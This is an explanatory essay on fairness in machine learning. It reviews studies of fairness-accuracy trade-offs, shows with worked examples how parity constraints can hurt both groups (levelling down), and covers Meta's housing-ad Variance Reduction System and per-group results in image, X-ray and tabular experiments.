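*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) measures how much accuracy is lost by making predictions fairer in four programmes that can help only some of the people who need help.

| Setting | What the model looks for | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people at risk of returning to jail | White and non-white people |
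| Housing inspections in San Jose, California | Buildings with serious safety violations | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| Student support in El Salvador | 10,000 students at risk of dropping out | Students who are old for their grade, and others |
| Crowdfunding for US classrooms | 1,000 requests at risk of going unfunded | Schools with more and less poverty |

They measured accuracy by precision, the share of selected cases that turned out to need help, and fairness by recall, the share of each group's cases needing help that the programme selected. They set a separate cutoff for each group to equalise recall without changing the length of the list, then tested the cutoffs on later data.

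Before the adjustment, the differences in recall ranged from 50% in the mental health programme to as much as 250% in the student programme. Afterwards, recall was much more equal, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any setting. None of the changes in precision was statistically significant, although the student data covered only a few years.

Equality barely reduced precision, but because the list stayed the same length, every place one group gained came from the other. The programmes still reached about as many needy cases in total, so this reallocation is close to the kind of transfer that the Pigou–Dalton principle favours.

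Other researchers have found much larger losses in accuracy. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared fairness methods on seven image datasets. One method, MCDP, penalises differences between groups during training. On the task of recognising wavy hair in celebrity photos, MCDP lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 80.3%. Accuracy for the worse-served sex fell from 83.8% to 77.1%, and the gap in accuracy widened slightly. Equality of selection rates did improve, from 67 to 93 on a scale where 100 is full equality.

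The two studies equalised different things. If women in the photos have wavy hair more often than men, a model has to make mistakes to give both sexes the label equally often. Equal recall doesn't require mistakes, because it compares only people who need help. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that their short lists mattered too. People just above and just below a high cutoff are about equally likely to need help, so swapping them barely reduces the number of people on the list who need it. They would expect a larger reduction in a programme with room for more people, or where the data predict need much less well for one group.

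### More data, more varied data and larger models

Developers can try to help a badly served group by collecting more data about it. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) found that groups that were rare in the original data, or that the model served badly, didn't reliably gain from a larger share of the training data. They varied each group's share from 0 to 100% while keeping the total amount of data fixed. A model that read chest X-rays did equally well on older patients whether or not its final training included any, but a model for skin lesions was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had trained on none of them.

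The better predictor was how differently the model represents two groups internally. If it represents ill patients from both groups in nearly the same way, and does the same for healthy patients, it can apply what it learns from one group to the other. In two large radiology models, balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, while balancing by the type or angle of the image raised average group accuracy by two or three percentage points. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) similarly found that removing the disadvantaged group from the training data significantly widened the gap in equality of opportunity in only two of its datasets.

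The gap can also be a misleading guide to which data to collect. In the face-detection experiments of *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), removing women's faces from the training data narrowed the gap between the sexes but made the model worse at detecting women.

Making existing data more varied has the opposite pattern. Tan and colleagues tested RandAugment, which randomly alters training images and wasn't designed to improve fairness. It raised average performance on all seven datasets and never lowered performance for the worse-served group. In their figures, the gap between groups widened on five of the seven datasets, although they describe the result as an improvement in both accuracy and fairness.

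Larger models often do the same. Tan and colleagues also tested several sizes of models that take both images and text, all released in 2024 or 2025. The figures below are averages over five datasets, one of which contains birds instead of people.

| Model family | Size (billions of parameters) | Accuracy for worse-served group | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 7 → 34 | 66.1% → 66.9% | 3.9 → 7.3 |
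| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 → 72 | 75.7% → 76.3% | 2.9 → 3.4 |
| Llama 3.2 | 11 → 90 | 69.3% → 70.5% | 10.1 → 11.1 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 → 27 | 61.6% → 74.4% | 10.5 → 3.2 |

In three of the four model families, the largest model performed better for the worse-served group than the smallest did, but it also had a wider gap between groups. The gap narrowed only in the Gemma 3 family. Larger models aren't reliably more accurate either, since a mid-sized Qwen model did worse than the smallest one on both measures.

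Studies that measure fairness in other ways disagree about whether larger models are fairer. *HALF* (2025) found that Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters scored about the same on fairness in medical, legal and mental health tasks. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) found that the larger of its 18 models were generally fairer. It tested whether a model's judgement stays the same when details about a person change, so it doesn't show whether accuracy rose for each group. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) concludes that a model's design and training data matter more than its size. Tan and colleagues likewise found that switching to another model family helped more than scaling up.

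### Where should the next dollar go?

Suppose a developer has Model 1, which is correct for 95% of people in group A (80% of the population) and 75% of people in group B. The developer can afford one more batch of records.

| Purchase | Gain for A | Gain for B | Gain in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records from A | 0.5 points | 0.1 points | 0.42 points |
| Records from B | 0 points | 1.5 points | 0.30 points |

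Both purchases are Pareto improvements, so the groups disagree only about who should gain more. A utilitarian buys records from A, because that raises the mean more. A prioritarian thinks a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and buys records from B if alpha, the degree of inequality aversion, is above about 1.5. Maximin also favours records from B.

But if records from B would raise B's accuracy by only 0.05 points, all three rules favour records from A, because even B would gain more from those. Maximin favours the data that most help the worst-off group, even if those data describe another group.

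*Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets* (Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues, 2022) applies this reasoning to a whole budget. In its example, a researcher has $1,000 to spend on labelled satellite images for a model that detects deforestation in four countries. An image costs $2 in country 3 and $1 elsewhere. Images from each country also improve the model somewhat for the others, and each additional image helps less as the dataset grows.

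| Strategy | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 | Country 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of images from each | 19.5 | 16.7 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 18.8 |
| Always buy for the worst-served country | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Maximise the mean | 25.5 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 25.5 | 21.4 |

To maximise the mean, the researcher buys no images from countries 2 and 3. Country 2 still does better than it would with equal numbers, because the money buys more images in total. Maximin favours the second strategy, since 18.8 is the most the budget can guarantee to every country. Of these three strategies, a prioritarian would choose the third unless alpha were above about 9, though a compromise between the second and third might be better.

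Developers rarely know in advance how much each group will gain from more data. Cai and colleagues suggest buying data in small batches, using the results so far to estimate the gain per dollar, and choosing whichever batch adds most to welfare. They tested this on simulated genetic data used to predict disease in people of European and African descent. Unlike in most real studies, the predictions were less useful for people of European descent. Always buying data from the worse-served group therefore meant spending the whole budget on people of European descent, even after extra data had almost stopped helping them, and giving up large gains for people of African descent. Utilitarians and most prioritarians would call that a waste, but under strict maximin any gain to the worst-off group justifies it.

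## Can a stricter parity rule hurt the group it is meant to protect?

Better data can help every group, but a developer limited to existing data may instead use a parity constraint, usually to help the group that gets fewer favourable decisions. Hu and Chen argue that a stricter constraint can hurt both groups. They begin by treating a classifier's decisions as if a social planner had made them.

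### The weights behind a set of decisions

Suppose the planner has a limited supply of some good and wants to maximise

W = w₁ × u₁ + w₂ × u₂ + …,

where u₁ is the first person's welfare, w₁ is the weight the planner gives it, and so on. If the good is divisible, the planner keeps moving it to wherever it adds most to W, and stops when a little more would add the same amount whoever got it. At that point w × m = k for each person, where m is the person's gain from a little more of the good and k is a constant that depends on the supply. The weight is therefore

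w = k / m,

so the less someone gains from the good, the more weight the planner must be giving them.

Anyone who knows the final allocation and can estimate each person's gain can infer the weights. For a yes-or-no decision such as a loan, m is the difference between a person's welfare with the loan and without it. In the example below, a classifier approves two of three applicants, and a loan raises welfare more for people who have less money.

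| Income | Gain from a loan (m) | Decision | Weight (k / m, with k = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 4 | Refuse | 1 |
| $40,000 | 2 | Approve | 2 |
| $80,000 | 1 | Approve | 4 |

With these weights, a loan to any of the three adds 4 to W, so the planner is indifferent between the classifier's decisions and some others. To prefer the classifier's decisions, the planner has to go beyond these weights, counting the $80,000 applicant's welfare at more than four times the $20,000 applicant's, and the $40,000 applicant's at more than twice. If the poorest applicant is the only member of group B, then B makes up a third of the applicants but gets less than a seventh of the total weight.

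Hu and Chen (2018) broke the tie by multiplying k / m by a factor that rises with the classifier's score. If two applicants have the same score, the richer one must still get the larger weight.

The lender may have no opinion about whose welfare matters and may just approve the people it expects to repay. If the poorest applicant would default and end up worse off, refusing them doesn't imply a low weight on their welfare. The accuracy of implied weights depends on the estimates of how much each person would gain or lose.

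### What happens as the tolerance shrinks

Hu and Chen's main result concerns the support vector machine, a standard type of classifier. It gives each person a score, a weighted sum of their recorded characteristics plus a constant, and makes a favourable decision if the score is above zero. A flat boundary therefore separates the people who get favourable decisions from everyone else. The classifier is trained to have a wide margin on either side of this boundary, with a penalty for each person inside the margin or on the wrong side.

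The fairness constraint limits how closely the scores track group membership:

|average of (z − z̄) × score| ≤ ε

Here z is 1 for members of group A and 0 for members of group B, z̄ is A's share of the data, and ε is the tolerance. The developer uses group membership to train the classifier but not to compute the score. Hu and Chen measure a group's welfare by the share of its members who get a favourable decision.

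Hu and Chen then track each person in the training data as ε shrinks. Each person has a number, μ, that measures their influence on the boundary. It is zero for people on the correct side of the boundary and outside the margin, at its maximum for people inside the margin or on the wrong side, and somewhere in between for people exactly on the margin's edge. As ε shrinks, μ changes linearly for people on the edge until somebody moves from one category to another. They call these moments breakpoints and treat them as the only points at which a decision can flip. Between breakpoints, a stricter rule worsens the classifier's fit to the data without changing anyone's decision.

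The invented figures below show how this can play out for ten people in each group, with one decision flipping at each step.

| Tolerance ε | Favourable decisions in A | Favourable decisions in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.16 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.12 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.08 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.04 | 5 | 4 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 |

When ε is tightened from 0.20 to 0.16, A loses one favourable decision and B is unaffected. Hu and Chen proved that steps like this occur at certain breakpoints, and they count the stricter classifier as worse by the Pareto test. This is weak evidence of harm, because decisions change for one person at a time, and the test counts a loss for A against the stricter rule even if B gains at the next step. Tightening from 0.20 to 0.12 gives stronger evidence, because both groups end up worse off. A developer who stopped at 0.12 would have hurt the group the rule was meant to protect, although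 continuing to zero would have helped it.

Hu and Chen's Theorem 2 states that someone who always prefers the decisions made under the smaller of two tolerances does not abide by the Pareto principle. One bad pair of tolerances is enough to establish this, so the theorem doesn't imply that stricter rules usually do harm. (Whether the Pareto principle should decide the matter is a separate moral question.)

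Hu and Chen demonstrated the result on the Adult census data, with women and men as the groups and a prediction of high income as the favourable decision. The constraint had no effect when ε was above about 0.175. Below that, both groups' welfare rose and fell as ε changed, and Hu and Chen marked several places where a stricter classifier was worse by the Pareto test than a looser one.

The paper's procedure for computing welfare treats everyone whose μ is at the maximum as misclassified, although its appendix notes that someone inside the margin may still be on the correct side of the boundary. The curves can therefore show a change for someone whose decision stayed the same. The general argument doesn't depend on this count, because decisions flip when the boundary moves across someone, and the constraint doesn't guarantee that the members of B it crosses will gain a favourable decision.

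### A small tolerance is not the same as a small gap

The constraint in this result limits differences in scores, but most people who want parity care about decisions. Developers often constrain scores instead because a rule about yes-or-no decisions is hard to optimise. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) describes the method as simply replacing the decision with the raw score. According to *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017), the resulting constraint is equivalent to limiting the difference between the groups' average characteristics, weighted as they are in the score.

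Two groups can have the same average score but very different rates of favourable decisions. Suppose five members of A have scores of 1, 1, 1, −1 and −1, and five members of B have scores of 5, −1, −1, −1 and −1. Both groups average 0.2, because the one high score in B offsets the four negative ones. The constraint therefore holds even with ε at zero, but 60% of A and only 20% of B get a favourable decision.

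*Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) found such extremely large scores for over 5% of people in both the Adult and the COMPAS data, almost all on the favourable side. *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and Von Luxburg, 2020) showed more generally that a model can satisfy many of these substitute constraints and still be surprisingly unfair.

Someone could therefore reply to Hu and Chen that their "more fair" classifiers weren't necessarily fairer, and that a rule about actual decisions might not hurt both groups. Whether the reply works depends on what information the classifier has about each person.

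### When the classifier can't see group membership

Yang, Chang and Chen (2026), in *Fairness May Backfire*, studied exact parity rules and the best possible classifier that obeys them, so their results cannot be due to substitute constraints, small samples or poor training. They covered equality in the rate of favourable decisions overall, among qualified people, and among unqualified people. The disadvantaged group is the one with the lower rate before the rule applies.

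If the classifier may use group membership, it has a separate cutoff for each group. The parity rule moves the two cutoffs in opposite directions, never lowering the disadvantaged group's rate or raising the other group's. As the tolerance shrinks, the disadvantaged group's rate can only rise or stay the same.

A stricter parity rule may hurt both groups if the classifier can't use group membership, as in US lending. In the next example, each group has 100 applicants, and the lender wants to make as few mistakes as possible. A mistake is lending to someone who defaults or refusing someone who would have repaid. The lender sees only which of three profiles each applicant fits.

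| Profile | Members of A | Members of B | Share who would repay | Decision without a rule | Decision with equal approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 90% | Approve | Approve |
| 2 | 40 | 10 | 60% | Approve | Refuse |
| 3 | 40 | 70 | 10% | Refuse | Refuse |
| **Approved** | | | | **60 in A, 30 in B** | **20 in A, 20 in B** |

The lender can equalise the approval rates by refusing everybody with profile 2, which adds 10 mistakes, or by approving everybody with profile 3, which adds 88. It chooses to refuse profile 2, so group A loses 40 loans and group B loses 10, although the rule was supposed to help B. A looser rule that allows a 15-point difference also hurts both groups, because the lender then refuses half the people with profile 2 and approves 40 people in A and 25 in B.

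Yang and colleagues call the ten members of B with profile 2 "masked" candidates, because their records resemble those of the other group. A lender that can't see group membership penalises profile 2 for being typical of A, which also hurts these ten members of B. If the lender could use group membership, it would refuse 30 of the 40 members of A with profile 2 and nobody in B, leaving each group with 30 approvals. This is still levelling down, since B gains nothing, but B doesn't lose either.

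The same mechanism can benefit both groups. If 48% of people with profile 3 would repay, approving them all would equalise the rates with the least loss in performance, and both groups would gain. Yang and colleagues proved that neither group's rate rises if the decisions that can be changed with the least loss all involve profiles typical of the advantaged group, and that neither falls if they all involve profiles typical of the disadvantaged group. In other cases, the direction of the change can depend on the tolerance.

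Hu and Chen claim that their findings extend to other convex training methods, which include many standard ones. They argue that if the paths of μ sometimes reverse direction, fairer outcomes needn't help the disadvantaged group, even when the paths aren't made of straight lines. That condition assumes much of what they need to prove. Yang and colleagues' results give the claim firmer support, since harm to both groups is possible even for the best classifier of any type that ignores group membership. But their results also limit the claim, because the best classifier that uses group membership can't harm the disadvantaged group on the rate that the rule equalises. A trained model may fall short of the best possible one, and Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues found in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) that existing fairness methods made image classifiers worse for every group.

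### Why the cheapest route to parity takes from one group

Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a separate mechanism that operates even when the parity rule is exact and the model knows everyone's group. A developer who wants as much accuracy as possible under the rule will change the decisions the model is least sure about, because changing those reduces accuracy least. Both groups usually have some decisions like this, so the developer takes favourable decisions from one group as well as giving them to the other.

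Suppose 100 people in each of two groups, A and B, have cancer. A hospital refers patients for a scan if a model puts their chance of cancer above 50%, and the scans find 90 of the cancers in A and 70 in B. A new rule requires the hospital to find the same number in each group. The hospital currently refers 20 patients in A with a 55% chance of cancer and doesn't refer 20 in B with a 45% chance. Everyone else it refers in A has at least a 75% chance, and everyone else it doesn't refer in B has at most a 25% chance.

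| Policy | Cancers found in A | Cancers found in B | Extra mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No parity rule | 90 | 70 | 0 |
| Parity with the fewest mistakes | 79 | 79 | 4 |
| Parity by referring more of B only | 90 | 90 | 24 |

To achieve parity with the fewest mistakes, the hospital stops referring the 20 uncertain patients in A and starts referring the 20 in B. It misses 11 more cancers in A and finds nine more in B. To help B without hurting A, it would also have to refer 44 patients with a 25% chance of cancer. That policy finds 20 more cancers and causes 44 more false alarms. Many hospitals would accept that trade-off, but a developer who counts a false alarm and a missed cancer as equally bad will reject it.

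Now suppose B has no patients near the cutoff, and all of B's missed cancers are among patients with a 25% chance of cancer. The hospital can comply with the least loss by no longer referring 32 patients in A. This is levelling down in the strict sense, because it brings A down to 70 without helping B.

Requiring the hospital to keep the number of referrals the same would improve this outcome. It would have to give each place it took from A to someone in B, and the best way to reach parity would be to move 24 places. It would find 76 cancers in each group, six more in each than under the parity rule alone. Baumann found a similar effect in simulations of online advertising, where a platform had to show important ads to different groups at equal rates. When competition between advertisers had large spillover effects, the platform's best option was to show the ads to fewer people in the better-off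 group, which helped nobody. Requiring it to show the ads as many times as before prevented this levelling down.

Group size also matters. If B had only five cancer patients instead of 100, each extra cancer found would raise its detection rate by 20 points. The hospital would then make the fewest mistakes by raising B's detection rate to 90% and leaving A's unchanged. Similarly, in the formulas that Yang and colleagues use, a rule that equalises favourable decisions moves the smaller group's cutoff further. Developers who seek accuracy are therefore most likely to worsen results for the better-off group when the two groups are similar in size or the worse-off group is larger.

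### When a favourable decision isn't a benefit

The lending results so far count every loan as a gain for the borrower. A rule can go wrong if it equalises something other than what people care about. *Protecting the Protected Group* (Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2019) gives an example in which a bank earns 1 from each repaid loan and loses 2 on each default, so it lends to anyone with more than a two-thirds chance of repaying. The figures here scale the example to 84 people in each group.

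| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who would repay | 49 | 28 |
| Loans without a rule | 56 | 28 |
| Share of those who would repay who get a loan | 86% | 100% |
| Loans under equality of opportunity | 56 | 24 |

If everyone values a loan equally, B starts out worse off because it gets half as many loans as A. But the regulator requires equality of opportunity, which compares only the people who would repay, and B has the higher approval rate among them. The bank could comply by lending to more people in A, but the remaining applicants there have only a 25% chance of repaying, so it is cheaper to refuse four reliable borrowers in B. This leaves B with even fewer loans and does not benefit A.

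Ben-Porat and colleagues proved that a stricter parity rule can't hurt the group it is meant to protect if the regulator's measure and people's actual welfare agree on which group is worse off. The regulator doesn't need to know exactly how much each person values a loan. The proof also requires that the bank can use group membership and that applicants with a given record don't lose from a loan on average.

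That last condition can fail, because a default may leave a borrower worse off than a refusal would have. As Ben-Porat and colleagues summarise it, *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) found that parity rules can push a bank to lend to members of the disadvantaged group who are likely to default, which lowers the group's average credit score. Yang and colleagues conclude that when a classifier can use group membership, a parity rule never raises the share of approved people in the disadvantaged group who are qualified, and may lower it. More defaults can then make the whole group look riskier.

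More lending can still help up to a point. With the values from Hertweck and colleagues' lending example, a loan is better for the applicant than a refusal if their chance of repaying is above 5/16, or about 31%, while the bank breaks even at about 91%. A parity rule that lowered B's cutoff from 91% to 60% would cost the bank money but help the new borrowers on average. Lowering it to 20% would also bring in people who would be better off without a loan.

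### Who gains and loses within a group

Group averages can hide some of these effects. If a stricter rule takes a loan from one member of B and gives it to another, Hu and Chen's measure of B's welfare doesn't change. Both groups can also lose on average while some of their members gain. Hu and Chen define the Pareto principle for individuals but apply it to groups, and the two versions can give different results when several decisions change at once.

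The result from Ben-Porat and colleagues is stronger in this respect. If the regulator's measure matches people's actual welfare and the bank can use group membership, everyone in the worse-off group who would have had a loan without the rule still gets one. But when the lender saw only profiles, ten members of B lost their loans. All ten were more likely than not to repay, and nobody else in B got a loan in their place.

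## How often do fairness methods make groups worse off in practice?

Hu and Chen's theorem and the lending examples show that a parity rule can hurt the people it is meant to help, but not how often this happens. Measuring that requires experiments that report results for each group. A method that narrows a gap may leave both groups worse off, or it may lower the better-off group's welfare and raise the other's. It may also lower the better-off group's welfare without changing the other's, which is levelling down in the strict sense.

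### Meta's system for housing ads

In 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, settled a US Department of Justice case accusing it of discriminatory advertising. Meta agreed to run a Variance Reduction System for housing ads. For each gender and racial group, the system compares the group's share of an ad's impressions (the times the ad appears on a screen) with its share of all the impressions the ad's target audience received in the past 30 days. If women account for 50% of the audience's recent impressions but 60% of this ad's, the difference is 10 points, and the system adjusts the advertiser's bids to bring the two shares closer. The settlement requires the difference to be at most 10 points by gender for 91.7% of ads with at least 1,000 impressions, and by race for 81% of them.

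According to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025), Meta can meet these targets without showing housing ads to more people. Showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as equal. The targets also count each ad equally, whatever its size, so Meta could meet them while leaving the biggest campaigns unbalanced. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% received 79% of the impressions. The settlement also does not prohibit Meta from closing a difference between groups by showing an ad less often.

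To measure the system's effects, the researchers ran 36 pairs of ads, each pair showing the same ad with the system on and with it off. Labelling an ad as housing switches the system on. Meta requires that label for real housing ads, so the researchers used ads for other things, including a hair product, golf and two universities, and labelled one copy of each as housing. Each ad had a budget of $20, and each target list had equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men from North Carolina's voter records.

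The system reduced the differences it targets. In all 18 pairs, the difference by race was above 10 points without the system and below 10 points with it. But ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average when the system was on, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. Most of that increase follows from the lower reach, because spending a fixed budget on a tenth fewer people raises the cost per person by about 11%.

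For the hair-product ad, which Meta's ordinary system shows mostly to Black users, Imana and colleagues also compared the number of people reached in each group. They made three comparisons by race and three by gender, and in four of the six the ad reached fewer people in both groups. In a fifth, reach fell heavily in one group without a matching gain in the other. These counts come from a corrected version of the paper, since the original miscalculated the figures for men. The four-in-six figure comes from one ad that the researchers picked for its skewed audience, so it isn't an estimate for housing ads in general. The two copies of each ad also went to different people, so competition from other advertisers may explain some of the differences.

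Both groups' losses were at least partly avoidable. The researchers split the $20 into four $5 campaigns, one for each combination of race and gender. In the vast majority of comparisons, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. They didn't compare the split campaigns with ordinary delivery, though, so some groups may still have done better before anyone tried to balance the audience.

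Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where it seems to have much less effect. With the system off, 60–65% of the people who saw the hair-product ad were Black. The share was 43–44% when the ad was labeled as housing, but still 55–60% when it was labeled as a job or credit ad.

### Penalties that waste accuracy

If every group loses, the cause may be the method and not equality itself. The tests by Tanji and colleagues on US employment data, in which a fairness penalty pulled models off the Pareto frontier, suggest that this is often so. A developer who adds a penalty minimises

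average loss + (strength of penalty × unfairness).

This formula doesn't guarantee that the model stays on the frontier, because the total can fall even when accuracy drops for both groups, if the unfairness score falls by enough.

A fairness method can fall short of the frontier without making both groups worse off than before. Suppose a developer starts with Model 1 from the earlier example (95% accuracy for group A and 75% for group B) and adds a penalty that leads to 90% for A and 80% for B. Group B has gained five points, but Model 2 would have given B 85% with the same 90% for A. The curves that Tanji and colleagues plot show shortfalls of this kind for women and men, but they don't by themselves show how often a penalty leaves both sexes worse off than ordinary training does.

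Their own method, BADR, avoids the waste by changing only how much each group counts in training. For two groups, it fits the model that minimises

q_A × (loss for A) + q_B × (loss for B), where q_A + q_B = 1.

It then adjusts the weights q_A and q_B to reduce the developer's chosen measure of unfairness, refits the model, and repeats. Under mild conditions, any model that minimises a weighted sum of the groups' losses is on the frontier, so the search only produces models on the frontier.

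Ordinary training also ends up on the Pareto frontier, so if switching to BADR changes the two groups' training losses, it raises one and lowers the other. Which group gains depends on the measure of unfairness, and there is no guarantee that either group gains on new data. BADR also can't close a gap that remains everywhere on the frontier, as happens when the inputs are skewed towards one group.

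In tests on 102 datasets with women and men as the groups, weighting the two sexes equally gave an average unfairness score of 0.343, and BADR cut it to 0.295. Mean accuracy barely changed (76.3% against 76.4%). The tests compared BADR only with other ways of choosing weights, so they don't measure how much accuracy each sex would gain if a developer replaced a penalty with BADR.

### One smaller gap, four different results

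The best-known evidence that both groups can lose comes from image recognition. In 2022 Zietlow and colleagues tested seven existing fairness methods on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, and measured accuracy separately for women and men. The models had to recognise 13 attributes, such as eyeglasses or a smile, and the researchers compared each method with an ordinary model of the same design. Accuracy for the worse-served sex fell under all seven methods, by 0.1 to 5.1 points. Accuracy for the better-served sex fell under six and hardly changed under the seventh.

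Six of the seven methods narrowed the gap in recall between groups, which is a standard measure of fairness, but five widened the gap in accuracy. Recall here is the share of people with an attribute whom the model recognises as having it. The table shows four of the methods, with percentages averaged over the 13 attributes.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Gap in recall | Recall, better-served sex | Recall, worse-served sex |
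|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the gap | 92.5 → 91.1 | 12.5 → 3.8 | 73.9 → 56.1 | 61.3 → 52.3 |
| Extra synthetic images | 92.5 → 92.1 | 12.5 → 9.1 | 73.9 → 70.4 | 61.3 → 61.3 |
| Reweighted training data | 91.8 → 91.5 | 15.2 → 7.7 | 72.3 → 67.4 | 57.1 → 59.7 |
| Separate final layers for each sex | 91.8 → 91.2 | 15.2 → 9.6 | 72.3 → 75.6 | 57.1 → 66.1 |

Most papers on fairness methods would report only mean accuracy and the gap. On those two measures, all four methods look similar, each giving up a little accuracy for a smaller gap, and the penalty looks the most successful. The last two columns show how their effects on each sex differ. The penalty lowered recall for both sexes, by 18 points for one and 9 for the other. The synthetic images lowered recall for the better-served sex and left it unchanged for the other. Reweighting raised recall for the worse-served sex but lowered it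 for the other, and separate final layers raised it for both.

A reader can sometimes work out each group's result from the average and the gap. If both describe accuracy, and the reader knows the groups' shares of the population and which group is ahead, then

accuracy for the better-off group = mean + (other group's share × gap).

For Model 1 this gives 91 + 0.2 × 20 = 95%. But papers usually report mean accuracy alongside a gap in a different metric, such as recall or the rate of favourable decisions, and then this calculation isn't possible.

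Even a table of recall by group can mislead. The separate final layers raised recall for both sexes but lowered accuracy for both by about 0.6 points, which suggests more false positives. A full report would therefore give each group's size, accuracy, and false positive and false negative rates, before and after the change, on data the model hasn't seen. It would also name the groups. The CelebA figures don't show how women or men did overall, because "better-served" means whichever sex did better on each attribute.

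### Chest X-rays

Losses for every group matter more in medicine, where a wrong prediction can delay treatment. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) trained models on two large collections of X-rays to detect a fracture, a collapsed lung or the absence of any problem. They divided patients by ethnicity, sex and age. Three of their methods penalise a model for breaking equalised odds.

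As the researchers strengthened the penalty, the gaps between ethnic groups closed, but no group's results improved. Whenever a group's recall rose, the model also made more false positives for that group. With a strong penalty, every group had a lower AUROC, which is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it. The predicted probabilities also became less reliable. None of the fairness methods tested, including some that aim to help the worst-served group, did better than balancing the groups in the training data.

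These results depend on labels that software extracted from radiologists' notes. A radiologist checked 1,200 reports that the software had labeled as showing no problem, and agreed with only 64% of those labels. The labels were least accurate for patients over 80, the age group for which the models also did worst. Bad labels may therefore explain part of the gap between age groups, and closing gaps may do more or less harm than the results show. The researchers found no significant differences in label quality between ethnic groups.

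### Census, credit and court records

Fairness methods were first designed for tabular data, where they more often move benefits from one group to another. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran sample code from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. With Fairlearn, they trained models to predict high income from the Adult census data. Requiring equal rates of favourable decisions helped women and hurt men, as did requiring equal recall. A third rule required the model to be right equally often about men and women without high incomes. Women had better results on that measure, so the rule helped men and hurt women. A reweighting method from AI Fairness 360 also raised women's results and lowered men's, while some of the toolkit's other sample code failed to narrow the gap even on the training data.

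Mittelstadt and colleagues call these results levelling down because they see no reason why one group had to lose for the other to gain. Their use of the term is broader than the strict one. Zietlow and colleagues apply it to cases in which every group loses. A count of papers that report "levelling down" would therefore combine three different outcomes.

*Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this kind of data. It tested eight methods on 44 tasks built from five datasets on income, reoffending, credit, bank deposits and healthcare needs. The percentages below are the shares of tasks with a large effect, and the ranges reflect differences between methods.

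| | Rose for the disadvantaged group | Fell for the privileged group |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of favourable decisions | 37.5–84.4% | 31.3–62.5% |
| Recall | 21.9–87.5% | 25.0–62.5% |

The two columns are separate counts, so they don't show how often the same model helped one group and hurt the other. But the methods that narrowed the gap most also tended to help the disadvantaged group most and hurt the privileged group most. Chen, Li and colleagues conclude that the methods are zero-sum, unlike those used in image and language tasks. For those tasks, they cite Maheshwari and colleagues, who defined groups by several attributes at once and found that fairness methods hurt the best-off group without helping the worst-off.

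They then applied the best of the eight methods to the disadvantaged group only. That group kept its gains, the privileged group lost nothing, and overall accuracy was about the same as when they applied the method to everybody. The overall rate of favourable decisions was only about one percentage point higher. Much of the privileged group's loss therefore seems unnecessary, at least where an organisation can make slightly more favourable decisions and may lawfully treat the groups differently. (Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a different way to avoid such losses, by setting minimum standards for each group.)

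The results for images and tables may differ partly because the studies measured different things. Chen, Li and colleagues counted favourable decisions and recall as benefits, while the X-ray study measured how well the models worked. Suppose a lender sees 100 applicants from one group, 50 of whom would repay. It approves 40 of those 50 and 10 of the others, so 80 of its decisions are correct. To satisfy a parity rule, it approves 20 more people, five of whom would repay. Approvals rise from 50 to 70 and recall rises from 80% to 90%, but the number of correct decisions falls from 80 to 70.

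| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 50% | 70% |
| Recall | 80% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |

The group is better off when measured by approvals and recall, but worse off when measured by accuracy. Fairness constraints on tabular data can also make models worse for every group, rather than helping one at another's expense. Zhang and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found this, one by Pfohl and colleagues and one by Lahoti and colleagues.

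### Why every group can lose

Large neural networks can often label every training image correctly. The error is then zero for both groups, so a rule that compares error rates already holds on the training data, and a penalty for breaking it has almost nothing to act on. In terms of noise, bias and variance, the first two are close to zero, and Zietlow and colleagues show that the gap on new images is roughly

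gap ≈ |variance for A − variance for B|.

A method that looks only at the training data can't see this gap, let alone correct it.

The gap in recall still narrowed on new images under most of the methods. Zietlow and colleagues suggest this is because anything that damages a model can push it towards equal recall. A model that answers at random, or gives everybody the same answer, has equal recall for both groups. They suspect that some penalties disrupt training and that some synthetic images are unsuitable, but they didn't test which of these caused the damage.

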